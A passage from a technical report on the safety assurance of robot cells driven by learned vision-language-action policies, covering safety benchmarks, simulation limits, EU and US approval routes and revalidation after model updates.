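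| Policy | Task set | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation | Runs completed but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Table | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0.5 | Table | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| OpenVLA | Table | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| π0.5 | Kitchen | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Fifteen policies completed more than 90 percent of the table tasks, but each broke a requirement in 18 to 28 percent of runs. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many kitchen tasks as π0.5 but was no safer. Requirements were broken in 58 percent of failed runs, compared with 22 percent of successful ones.

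The scenes contain no people, and a bowl pushed 6 mm counts as a violation, so these percentages are not injury rates. Some violations may come from the task itself. When the task was to take an object out of a kitchen drawer, every successful run of every policy broke a requirement. An integrator who saw this in a cell should consider redesigning the drawer before retraining the policy.

The margins also identify successful runs that were unsafe, which a success count can't do. The group used 607 pairs of runs, each pair starting from the same state, to train π0.5 to prefer the safer run. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on one set of table tasks.

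Some requirements concern the order of events and can't be checked at a single moment. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines ten such rules, for example that a grasp must stay stable until release, or that the gripper may let go only when the object is fully inside the cabinet. It monitors seven policies on 90 tasks and divides the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, because otherwise a policy that hardly moves would look safe.

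On the table tasks, the more successful policies broke fewer rules per occasion, and the correlation was nearly perfect. In the kitchen, the more successful policies tended to break more rules per occasion, but with only five policies the correlation was not statistically significant. Violations per occasion rose from about 0.03 in the shortest tasks to 0.075 in the longest. Factory tasks can last much longer than a benchmark episode, so short tests may make a policy look safer than it will be over a full shift.

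*OopsieVerse*, another 2026 benchmark, measures damage to objects. According to *SafeVLA-Bench*, it scores each object's "health" from 0 to 100, deducts points for impacts, heat and spilled liquid, and counts a task as safely completed only if every object stays above 95. These scores have no established relation to human injury.

### Testing in a learned video simulator

A physics simulator needs a model of every object, and soft objects and liquids are hard to model. A learned simulator instead predicts what the robot's cameras would record. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The policy receives the starting images and outputs a sequence of arm positions. The video model generates the frames those positions would produce in four camera views, the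 policy receives the new frames, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People watch the resulting video and judge whether the task succeeded.

The group checked these predictions against more than 1,600 trials with real two-armed robots. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy by performance, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The group then used an image editor to add objects such as a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar item to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. Under these changes, the strongest policy's predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is an exact linear relation. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated policy reached for a banana instead.

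The safety test used scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on it. The group repeated both scenes on a real robot, using props, and saw the same unsafe behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the candidate scenes, but no optimiser chose them.

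A learned simulator is therefore good at showing which situations deserve attention. It can't measure how hard the gripper would press on the hand, because its output is video. Its errors also differ from those of a physics simulator. In one run, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A simulated collision with such an object would be a false alarm.

### Simulated and real contact

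Force is difficult to simulate even with a physics engine. *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that MuJoCo, the engine it relies on, resolves contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. For the UR10e's 44 ms impact on a clamped hand, recording the force only every 20 ms could understate the peak by 24 percent, so a real force of 170 N would appear as 129 N and pass the 140 N limit.

Simulating the body and the arm adds further errors. Huck's group estimates collision forces with the formula from ISO/TS 15066. Svarny and colleagues found that this formula overestimates forces in some parts of a robot's workspace and underestimates them in others. For the six cells, the estimate ignored the direction of motion, so the software could report a dangerous collision when the arm was moving away from the worker. A person therefore had to replay each finding and decide whether it was realistic.

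Human motion is even harder to simulate. In the six cells, the worker walked at 1.6 m/s or stood still, and could not stumble, snatch at a falling part or pull a hand away. The later workflow model leaves out deviations in the walking path. Recorded motion is more natural, but it does not respond to the simulated arm. Cui's group says that its benchmark can't fully capture contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

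Few results come from real hardware. *SafeVLA-Bench* includes a small trial on an SO-101, a physical robot arm, in which people labelled videos for two of the eight requirements. Four of the 26 successful runs (15 percent) were unsafe. This confirms that unsafe successes happen outside simulation, but with so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percent.

### When the search finds nothing

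A search that finds no violation doesn't show that the cell is safe. A hazard may lie in a part of the search space that the optimiser never tried, or the simulation may omit it. The runs without violations also don't put a statistical bound on the violation rate, because the runs an optimiser chooses are neither independent nor typical. An integrator who wants such a bound needs a separate test on randomly drawn scenes, and the bound will apply only to the simulated cell.

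Planted flaws, like those in Huck's cells, can show how thorough a search is. The integrator could narrow a scanner zone or raise the payload in the simulation and count how often the search finds the problem. A clean result on the real design is stronger evidence if the search finds nine in ten planted flaws than if it finds two. The count doesn't measure how well the search finds hazards unlike the planted ones.

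### Using the results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Search results contribute to it first by identifying hazards. Huck and colleagues point out that safety standards require the hazard analysis to cover workers' mistakes as well as the intended workflow, and that engineers currently do this largely from experience and checklists. Each realistic finding becomes an entry in the risk assessment, and the integrator removes the hazard or shows that it is acceptable. Huck and colleagues present their method as a supplement to other analyses.

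The results can also guide the choice of physical tests. An integrator with 30 force measurements to make could take 20 at the places and postures where the search found the highest forces, and 10 at places chosen without the simulation, to check whether the search missed something. If the gauge reads 160 N where the simulator predicted 120 N, the prediction is 25% too low at that point. The real force could then exceed 140 N in any contact simulated above 105 N. For hazards such as the hand beside the red block, the tester can put an instrumented dummy hand in the scene and run the real policy.

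The measurements then support the speed limit. Simulated forces, a benchmark score or a search that finds no dangerous behaviour can't replace them. The integrator should record the requirement, the ranges searched, the number of runs, the random seeds and the versions of the simulator and policy, so that an assessor can replay a finding and the integrator can repeat the search on a later version of the policy.

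## Legal approval and third-party certification

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires certification of a learned policy as such. For most cobot cells, the integrator assesses the cell and signs off on its safety case. But EU law requires outside assessment of some products, and whether a cell contains one depends largely on whether a neural network performs a safety function.

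### Who is responsible for the arm, the cell and the policy

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a machine and sells it under their own name, or makes it for their own use. An integrator who builds a robot cell for a customer is therefore its manufacturer, as is a factory that assembles a cell for itself.

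Like ISO 10218-1, the Regulation usually treats a robot arm on its own as incomplete and calls it "partly completed machinery". The arm's maker supplies a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. The integrator then issues the declaration of conformity for the finished cell and affixes the CE marking, which indicates that the machine meets the EU's requirements.

| Item | Who is responsible | Is outside assessment compulsory in the EU? |
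|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Its maker | No, although many makers buy a certificate to ISO 10218-1 |
| Safety component sold separately, such as a laser scanner | Its maker | For listed types, unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards |
| Complete cell | The integrator, or a factory building for itself | Normally not |
| Learned policy with no safety function | The integrator, as part of the cell | No |

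Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that the product meets the legal requirements they cover.

The table omits the firm that supplies the policy because the Machinery Regulation covers software sold on its own only if it is a safety component. A company that rents out a VLA to generate motion has no duties under the Regulation, and the integrator is responsible for every motion the VLA produces. If the company instead sells the model as a means of stopping the arm when a person approaches, it becomes the manufacturer of a safety component and needs its own assessment. An integrator should therefore check whether the supplier's manuals and sales material rule out safety uses.

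The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026, so an injured worker may be able to claim compensation from the policy's developer. The integrator still has the same duty to make the cell safe.

A cell that lacks only the software for its foreseen application already counts as a machine under the Regulation. An integrator who delivers a cell for the customer to load with its own policy therefore has to assess it for that use, and can do so by assessing the full range of motion the cell permits. National workplace safety rules require the employer to assess the workplace, train the workers and keep the cell within its instructions. An employer who loads a policy for a task the integrator did not foresee may take on the manufacturer's duties if the change counts as a substantial modification.

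The Regulation exempts machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory, where most experiments with VLAs have taken place. The exemption does not cover a pilot on a production floor.

### When a notified body has to assess the system

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists, in two parts, the categories of product that may need one. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, a notified body is obligatory for products in Part A. The minutes also state that manufacturers of products in Part B may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and otherwise need a notified body too. Robot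 arms and robot cells are in neither part.

In the European Parliament's summary, two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that perform their safety function by machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, where the maker has not put the system on the market separately. For this machinery, the notified body assesses only the learned system, and the manufacturer assesses the rest of the machine.

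Three of the procedures that EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists from the Regulation involve a notified body. This body can examine a representative design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or verify a single machine. The last option suits an integrator who builds a one-off cell.

### A frozen network that detects people

Most deployed networks are frozen, meaning their parameters do not change after training. It is unclear whether a frozen network has "self-evolving behaviour", because the Regulation does not define the term (Cristal Standards, 2025). The term could cover only systems that keep learning in the factory, or also those that stopped learning after training. The same article, as published by the testing company Intertek (2025), favours a reading based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. Testing companies would gain work from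 a wide reading, so their view needs independent support.

The wording favours the narrow reading, since a frozen detector's behaviour doesn't evolve once it is in use. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety software "including AI systems" and the adopted text replaced those words with the more specific phrase.

The purpose of Part A supports the wide reading. Under the European Union's criteria, a high-risk category belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions apply to a frozen people detector at least as much as to one that keeps learning.

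The answer matters less if a company sells the detector separately, because the detector then needs a notified body under either reading. It is a protective device designed to detect people, a category that Part B already lists. The manufacturer could avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover everything relevant, and no such standard covers learned detection. Existing standards are unlikely to be accepted as covering it. In April the European Commission was reviewing about 670 standards for use under the Regulation and planned to restrict their citation where they fall short of new requirements, including those on AI safety.

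The readings lead to different results when an integrator trains a detector and builds it into one cell. Nobody has put that detector on the market separately, so the Part B category does not apply. The wide reading requires a notified body to assess the detector, while the narrow one lets the integrator assess it alone, even though a small integrator probably has less test data than a sensor maker. The integrator would do well to hire an assessor anyway, since the reliability target is the same and the same questions would arise after an injury.

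The Commission has not settled the point. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. The drafts on AI safety functions were not among them and still lacked full approval from the official guide's editors. The official guide will not be binding, so a court could read the term differently.

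### A policy with no safety function

The Machinery Regulation, like the machine-safety standards, defines a safety function by its role in reducing risk. A VLA that only outputs joint targets creates risks that the safety layer reduces, so the VLA falls outside both machine-learning categories in Part A, even if it keeps learning after deployment. The integrator can assess the cell without a notified body, provided that every protective measure works whatever the policy does.

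The integrator can lose this position through the risk assessment, without changing any software. If the integrator justifies a higher speed because the policy was trained to avoid hands, or an unguarded knife because a second model checks each plan, those networks perform safety functions, since they reduce a risk and their failure would increase it. A policy that sets the payload value also performs a safety function.

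Even a policy with no safety function must comply with the Regulation's essential requirements. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, these include a rule that the system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Monitored boundaries are good evidence that the machine stays within its movement space. The task is harder to confine if workers can type any instruction, which is another reason to replace free text with a list of approved instructions. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the rule does not formally apply to most policies, but an integrator loses little by meeting it.

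### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system in a machine as high-risk if the system is a safety component or is itself a product under machinery law, and if the law requires third-party assessment of the product concerned.

The AI Act defines safety components more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, because it includes components whose failure would endanger people, whatever their purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a component with a safety function as an AI vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop. Its example of a component without that purpose is an AI system that manages lift doors, which the provider may intend only for efficient operation but which could still injure someone if it malfunctioned.

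A VLA that handles sharp parts could qualify in the same way. The integrator could argue that the safety layer makes the VLA's failures harmless, but this works only if the integrator has also dealt with hazards that speed and force limits do not prevent, such as a gripper dropping a casting on someone's foot. The draft guidelines lend the argument some support, since under them a failure has to endanger people in the context of the product and not merely in theory.

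For most cells, the condition on outside assessment determines whether the AI is high-risk. A cell with a VLA and a conventional safety layer is not in Annex I, so the VLA is not high-risk even if its failure could injure someone. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat products in both parts of Annex I as high-risk, even if the manufacturer may use harmonised standards instead of a notified body. A frozen detector sold separately is therefore high-risk on that view, while one built into a single cell is high-risk only if it belongs in Part A. The EU amended the Act two months after the draft.

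The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It keeps both kinds of safety component but specifies that a safety function is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

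The larger change for robots is that the Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only the Act's classification rule, a new article under which EU countries may allow testing in real-world conditions, and some closing provisions still apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission instead has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle avoid two separate assessments, but that the requirements have moved rather than disappeared. Their practical effect will depend on how the Commission writes them.

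| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on notified bodies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses outside product law, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

A notified body may have to assess a learned detector under the Machinery Regulation up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

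The move also removes some help for integrators. The AI Act requires the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access it will give the maker of a high-risk system. That article no longer applies to machinery, and the European Union did not include it among those the Commission must carry over. An integrator who uses a supplier's model in a safety function therefore has to negotiate these terms. The contract should cover the model's known failures, notice of new versions and the right to stay on an old one.

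### The United States

No US federal agency approves industrial robots or cells before use. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces duties that fall mainly on employers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating a machine's power during maintenance. Where no rule applies, they can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

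ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, is the American adoption of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Following it is voluntary unless a contract requires it, but it has some legal weight. To cite an employer under the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed, and a published consensus standard is good evidence of both. An employer who follows the standard also has a better defence.

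OSHA's electrical rules often lead employers to buy equipment tested by a recognised laboratory, but this testing mainly addresses shock and fire, so it provides little evidence that a camera will detect a crouching worker. An American employer could use an uncertified neural network to detect people without prior approval, but would have to defend that choice after an inspection or an injury. The integrator's risk comes mainly from its contract and product-liability claims.

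### What an inspection, a certificate and a declaration prove

In an inspection report, an inspector records how a particular version of a product compares with a list of requirements. A component certificate goes further, because a certification body takes responsibility for the decision that the component meets a named standard, usually under conditions set out in a safety manual. A declaration of conformity is the manufacturer's legal statement about the complete cell. It identifies who is responsible, but for most cobot cells no outsider has checked it. Even if a robot maker has an inspection report on its software and a certificate for its safety processor, the integrator must still show that the stop works with the actual gripper and table.

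NVIDIA's inspection laboratory shows why buyers should distinguish between these documents. The laboratory only prepares partners for certification by outside bodies. According to NVIDIA (2026), ANAB, the accreditation arm of the American standards body ANSI, has accredited the laboratory. That accreditation covers the laboratory's competence and impartiality as an inspector and does not certify the robots the laboratory inspects. NVIDIA also describes TÜV Rheinland's work on its robot platform as inspection for "certification readiness", which is a weaker claim than certification.

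Agility Robotics plans to use the laboratory to make sure its robot Digit meets IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before final certification. An inspector can use TR 5469 as a guide but can't find that a robot conforms to it, because it sets no requirements.

NVIDIA sells the chips and safety software whose integration its laboratory inspects. It also claims in its announcement that six certification bodies, including TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions, recognise the laboratory as part of their own process. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees a commercial strategy in this. If certifiers become used to evidence in NVIDIA's format, a robot maker that uses another chip may face a slower and more expensive assessment, even if its design is equally safe. NVIDIA also has input into the standards. Riccardo Mariani was its vice-president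 for industry safety when he helped to present the draft of TR 5469 in 2022.

NVIDIA's influence is partly legitimate, because standards committees need to know how graphics processors fail, and few people outside chip companies do. National bodies vote on ISO and IEC drafts, and the certification body, not NVIDIA's laboratory, decides whether to issue a certificate. In the EU, a notified body must be independent of the product it assesses, so NVIDIA could not fill that role for its own platform. No published evidence shows that the laboratory has favoured a product. The remaining risk is that a certifier accepts the laboratory's findings without repeating the important tests. A buyer can ask which tests the certifier ran itself, and whether a maker using another chip could have submitted the same evidence.

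### Approval routes by configuration

| Configuration | Route in the EU from January 2027 | Route in the United States | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety layer only; the policy has no safety function | The integrator assesses the cell and signs the declaration | No approval; the employer answers to OSHA, with R15.06-2025 as the benchmark | Whether the rule on staying within a defined task applies to a frozen policy |
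| Learned people detector, sold separately | A notified body assesses the detector; the integrator assesses the cell | No approval; a certificate is voluntary | Which tests are sufficient, and what the AI requirements due by August 2028 will contain |
| Learned people detector, built into one cell | A notified body assesses the detector if "self-evolving" includes frozen networks; otherwise the integrator does | As above | The meaning of "self-evolving", which also decides whether the detector is high-risk |
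| Learned policy that affects a safety parameter, such as payload | As for the built-in detector | As above | How anyone could show that a VLA is reliable enough; removing its access to the parameter avoids the question |

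## Revalidating a cell after the model changes

An approval covers one configuration of a cell: a particular arm, gripper, task and set of safety settings. Learned policies change much more often than these do. An integrator may fine-tune a policy on 50 new demonstrations, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without anyone touching the cell. If every change meant repeating all the force and stopping measurements, owners would either stop updating or update without telling anyone. The integrator therefore needs a way to decide which evidence remains valid after each change.

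### The standards on changes

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis, which determines how a change to one function or component affects others in the same system or in other systems. Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project*, part of a manual for safety controllers, says this analysis must come before anyone modifies a certified safety system. It also says a validation test is valid only for the application tested, so a safety program moved to another installation needs validating again with the new sensors and wiring. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* says the analysis should identify, among other things, new hardware and software requirements, the tests to repeat and the competent people to do the work. Assessment criteria from The 61508 Association (2023) call for a check at installation that the new files are intact and have completely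 replaced the old ones.

These rules cover the safety system, which does not include a policy with no safety function. A new policy can still affect that system, for example by causing more protective stops, so the same analysis is useful when the policy is the component that changes. But fine-tuning can shift every parameter of a network, so nobody can show by argument that the new policy has kept any particular behaviour of the old one. Someone has to retest that behaviour or base the evidence on something other than the policy.

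Replacing the policy changes what the integrator validated under ISO 10218-2, because the task program is part of the robot application. ISO lists remote interventions among the topics for the instruction handbook, so the handbook is a natural place to state who may replace a policy remotely.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

The old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on which changes required a new CE marking, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification", and a change has to meet all four of these conditions:

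1. Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The cell then needs either a new guard or protective device that requires a change to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

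Whoever makes such a modification becomes the manufacturer of the affected machinery. They must reassess its conformity and declare it on their sole responsibility, but they do not have to repeat tests on unaffected machinery in the same assembly.

If a factory loads a policy that can also handle sheet glass, and the risk assessment calls for a light curtain wired into the safety controller, the factory becomes the manufacturer unless the integrator had planned for glass. Lowering a monitored speed limit would probably not count as a substantial change, because it adds no guard. Bolting a fixed screen to the table would probably not count either, because it leaves the safety control system unchanged. An update that falls outside this narrow definition can still make the cell unsafe. An employer who loads a policy that makes the robot bump workers three times as often has to deal with that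 risk whether or not the law calls the change substantial.

The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who sells finished cells and later sends out new policies should check this rule first. If a supplier replaces a hosted model without telling the factory, the supplier arguably carries out the modification, but the definition does not mention that case. The European Commission's guide may eventually help, but IBF Solutions reports that the chapters approved in November 2026 cover protection against software corruption, not substantial modification.

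In a recital, the European Union says the manufacturer's risk assessment should also address software updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market. Under the second condition, an integrator who assesses a defined range of future policies at the start can therefore keep updates within that range from counting as substantial modifications.

### Questions to ask about each change

For every update, the integrator can work through five questions in order:

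1. Does the safety configuration still match the validated one? If not, repeat the tests that depend on the changed settings.
2. Has anything physical changed, such as the parts, the gripper, a fixture or a camera mount? If so, repeat the measurements that the change could make worse.
3. Does the assessment rely on how the policy behaves? If so, test that behaviour again on the new version.
4. Does the remaining risk call for a new protective measure? If so, add it and check whether the change is a substantial modification.
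5. Can the previous version be restored? If so, record the new version and release it in stages.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Force and stopping measurements, tests of the safety functions | Any behaviour the assessment relies on, and the number of stops and contacts per shift |
| New instruction or task | Force and stopping measurements, if the task stays within the assessed envelope | Each pairing of object and destination, where workers stand and reach, likely misunderstandings |
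| New object, tool or payload | Force measurements taken with a heavier and sharper object | Pressure at the new edges, force and stopping distance with the new load, the payload setting, the grip after a stop |
| New camera for the policy | Force and stopping measurements, unless the camera is on the arm | The policy's behaviour, as for new weights, and the added mass and edges of a camera on the wrist |
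| New camera for a learned person detector | Force measurements | Missed approaches, delay and separation distance |
| New safety settings | Whatever does not depend on the changed setting | The function at its new value, force and stops if a limit rose, clamping gaps if a boundary moved |

A robot controller's configuration checksum, a short number calculated from the stored safety settings, shows whether those settings have changed. The integrator records it at validation, reads it again after the update, and files both values with the impact analysis. The integrator should then briefly test the limits, because normal operation may never trigger a shutdown function, as Rockwell Automation notes.

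A matching checksum shows only that the stored settings have not changed. A longer tool, a trolley parked beside the table or a wrong payload value set by a running program can invalidate the assessment without changing the checksum. The policy also needs a fingerprint, such as a cryptographic hash of the weights file, so that an inspector can tell which version was running.

### Does a weights-only update need revalidation?

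New weights do not require revalidation for force and distance if the safety layer has not changed and the integrator assessed every motion it permits. The new policy can then only choose differently among motions that are already acceptable. For hazards such as blades and hot tools, skipping revalidation also requires physical measures that keep them out of reach of any policy.

The argument fails if the integrator used the old policy's observed behavior as evidence. Suppose the integrator sized a scanner zone from the highest speed seen in a week of operation, 0.8 m/s, rather than from the monitored limit of 1.5 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and margins of 0.30 m, the separation distance was 1.18 m. If the arm moves at 1.4 m/s under the new weights, the required distance is 1.89 m, and a person can reach the arm before it stops.

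A policy's habits can also involve objects. If the old policy ignored the screwdrivers on the bench in 2,000 runs, the integrator may have left them there, and the new policy may pick one up.

A change in contact frequency is harder to notice. Suppose the old policy touched a worker's hand once in 1,000 picks, the cell makes 500 picks a day, and one contact in 50 leaves a small cut. That is one cut every 100 days, which the assessment might accept. If new weights triple the contact rate, there is a cut about every 33 days, although every contact stays within the force limit. The checksum would not change in any of the three examples.

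If the network is responsible for detecting people and triggering the stop, new weights replace part of the safety function. Test results and certificates for the old version do not establish how reliable the new one is, even if the hardware and surrounding code are identical.

### What fine-tuning changes outside the trained task

Training a policy on one new task can damage its other skills. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*) took a VLA trained on 117 simulated tabletop tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time, with about 45 demonstrations each. They then tested it on 20 of the old tasks. The longer they trained it, the worse it did on the old tasks, and with too much training its performance on the new task also fell. It also did much worse on the new task when they moved the objects or changed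 the background. Most customers would fine-tune on a similar scale, so a cell retrained to load a new bracket may handle the old ones differently.

The group's remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. On real robots, the merged policies succeeded about 40 percent more often in new situations than the best earlier fine-tuning methods. A merged policy is also a new version, and tests of the two sets of weights that went into it do not show how it behaves.

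Fine-tuning can also erase general knowledge. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that OpenVLA did substantially worse than the vision-language model it came from in nearly every domain, above all on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Only its knowledge of colours survived, probably because colours help a robot to find things. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the mismatch between internet data and robot data, and avoid it by describing the robot's movements in words during training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) still describes the loss as the usual result of robot fine-tuning. An integrator should therefore not assume that a policy can recognise a warning label just because its parent model could.

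Not all the evidence agrees. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models forget little when they learn tasks one after another. Differences in pretraining or fine-tuning may explain the conflict, but an integrator can't tell from the literature which result applies to a particular policy.

These experiments measured lost skills, which mostly lead to more failed tasks. A policy can also become more dangerous as it improves. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, policies that got better at safe tasks also completed more of the dangerous ones. The earlier and later versions came from the same training run, so they differed only in their weights. Outside robotics, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training data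 can weaken a model's safety training.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose the old version breaks a stated requirement in 0.1 percent of runs, and the integrator wants to know whether the new one does so in 0.3 percent. To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

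At the 5 percent level, two versions with equal rates would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. With 80 percent power, the test detects a real rise of this size four times out of five, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. The result is

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 0.00399}{0.002^2}\approx 7{,}800.$$

The old version would break the requirement about 8 times in those runs, and the new one about 23 times. At one run a minute, testing both versions takes 11 days of continuous running. The integrator can reuse the old version's results for the next update if the test scenes stay the same.

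| Old rate | New rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 78,500 |

Shorter tests can easily miss an increase in violations. If the violation rate has tripled to 0.3 percent, a test of 300 runs still has a 41 percent chance of showing none. When comparing versions, it is better to set the largest acceptable increase beforehand and accept the new version only if the data rule out a larger one, because finding no significant difference does not show that the versions are equally safe.

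Simulation can supply this many runs, starting with the scenes where earlier searches found violations, but it models contact forces poorly. Assessing the whole envelope takes less work in the long run because the integrator then has fewer claims about the policy's behaviour to justify after each update.

### Staged release, version locking and rollback

Before a new version works beside people, the integrator can run it on recorded camera images and compare its commands with the old version's. This shows where the two disagree, but not what would have happened next, because the recorded scene does not react to the new commands. The new version can then control the arm behind a temporary fence, later in one attended cell at reduced speed, and finally in the other cells.

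Each stage needs a rule for restoring the old version. Suppose the old version commanded a speed above the monitored limit in 0.1 percent of picks, and the integrator restores it if the new version exceeds the limit four times in its first 500 picks. A new version with the same 0.1 percent rate would trigger this rule less than once in 500 releases. A version with a rate of 2 percent would trigger it 99 percent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.3 percent would trigger it only about 7 percent of the time. The early stages therefore catch large regressions within a day, but a tripling of the rate can go unnoticed for weeks.

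Version locking means the cell runs only an approved version of the model. With a local policy, the gateway between the policy's computer and the robot can block commands unless the hash of the weights is on the approved list. A hosted model has no local file to check, so the supplier has to send a version identifier with every reply and comply with the contract.

Rolling back to an earlier model may also require restoring the camera position, driver, safety filter settings and list of instructions it was used with, so the integrator should store these with the weights and practise restoring everything. If the supplier hosts the model, the customer can roll back only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

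The European Union's Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, and its control system has to allow a five-year log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded. A policy with no safety function is not safety software, so the five-year rule does not cover its versions. A model on a remote server is arguably not installed on the machine, so the first rule may not cover it either. The integrator should still log the policy's version, the instruction, the safety checksum and every stop, because otherwise nobody can tell after an injury whether an update contributed to it. A European standard on protecting machines against corruption, EN 50742, should give more detail. In April the European Commission's expert group heard that its publication was planned for October 2026.

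### Agreeing on updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same conflict with medical devices that use machine learning, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts, each with a counterpart in a cobot cell.

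| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a cobot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Fine-tuning on new demonstrations with three approved brackets, with no new parts, cameras or instructions |
| Modification protocol | Methods for data, retraining, testing and release, with criteria for passing | 7,800 simulated runs, a fixed margin for violations, a test of the limits on the real arm, staged release |
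| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls them | More stops or contacts per shift, loss of old skills, the combined effect of several updates |

If revalidation allows each version to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates can raise the violation rate from 0.1 to 1.1 percent without any of them failing. The integrator should therefore compare every update with the version used in the original assessment.

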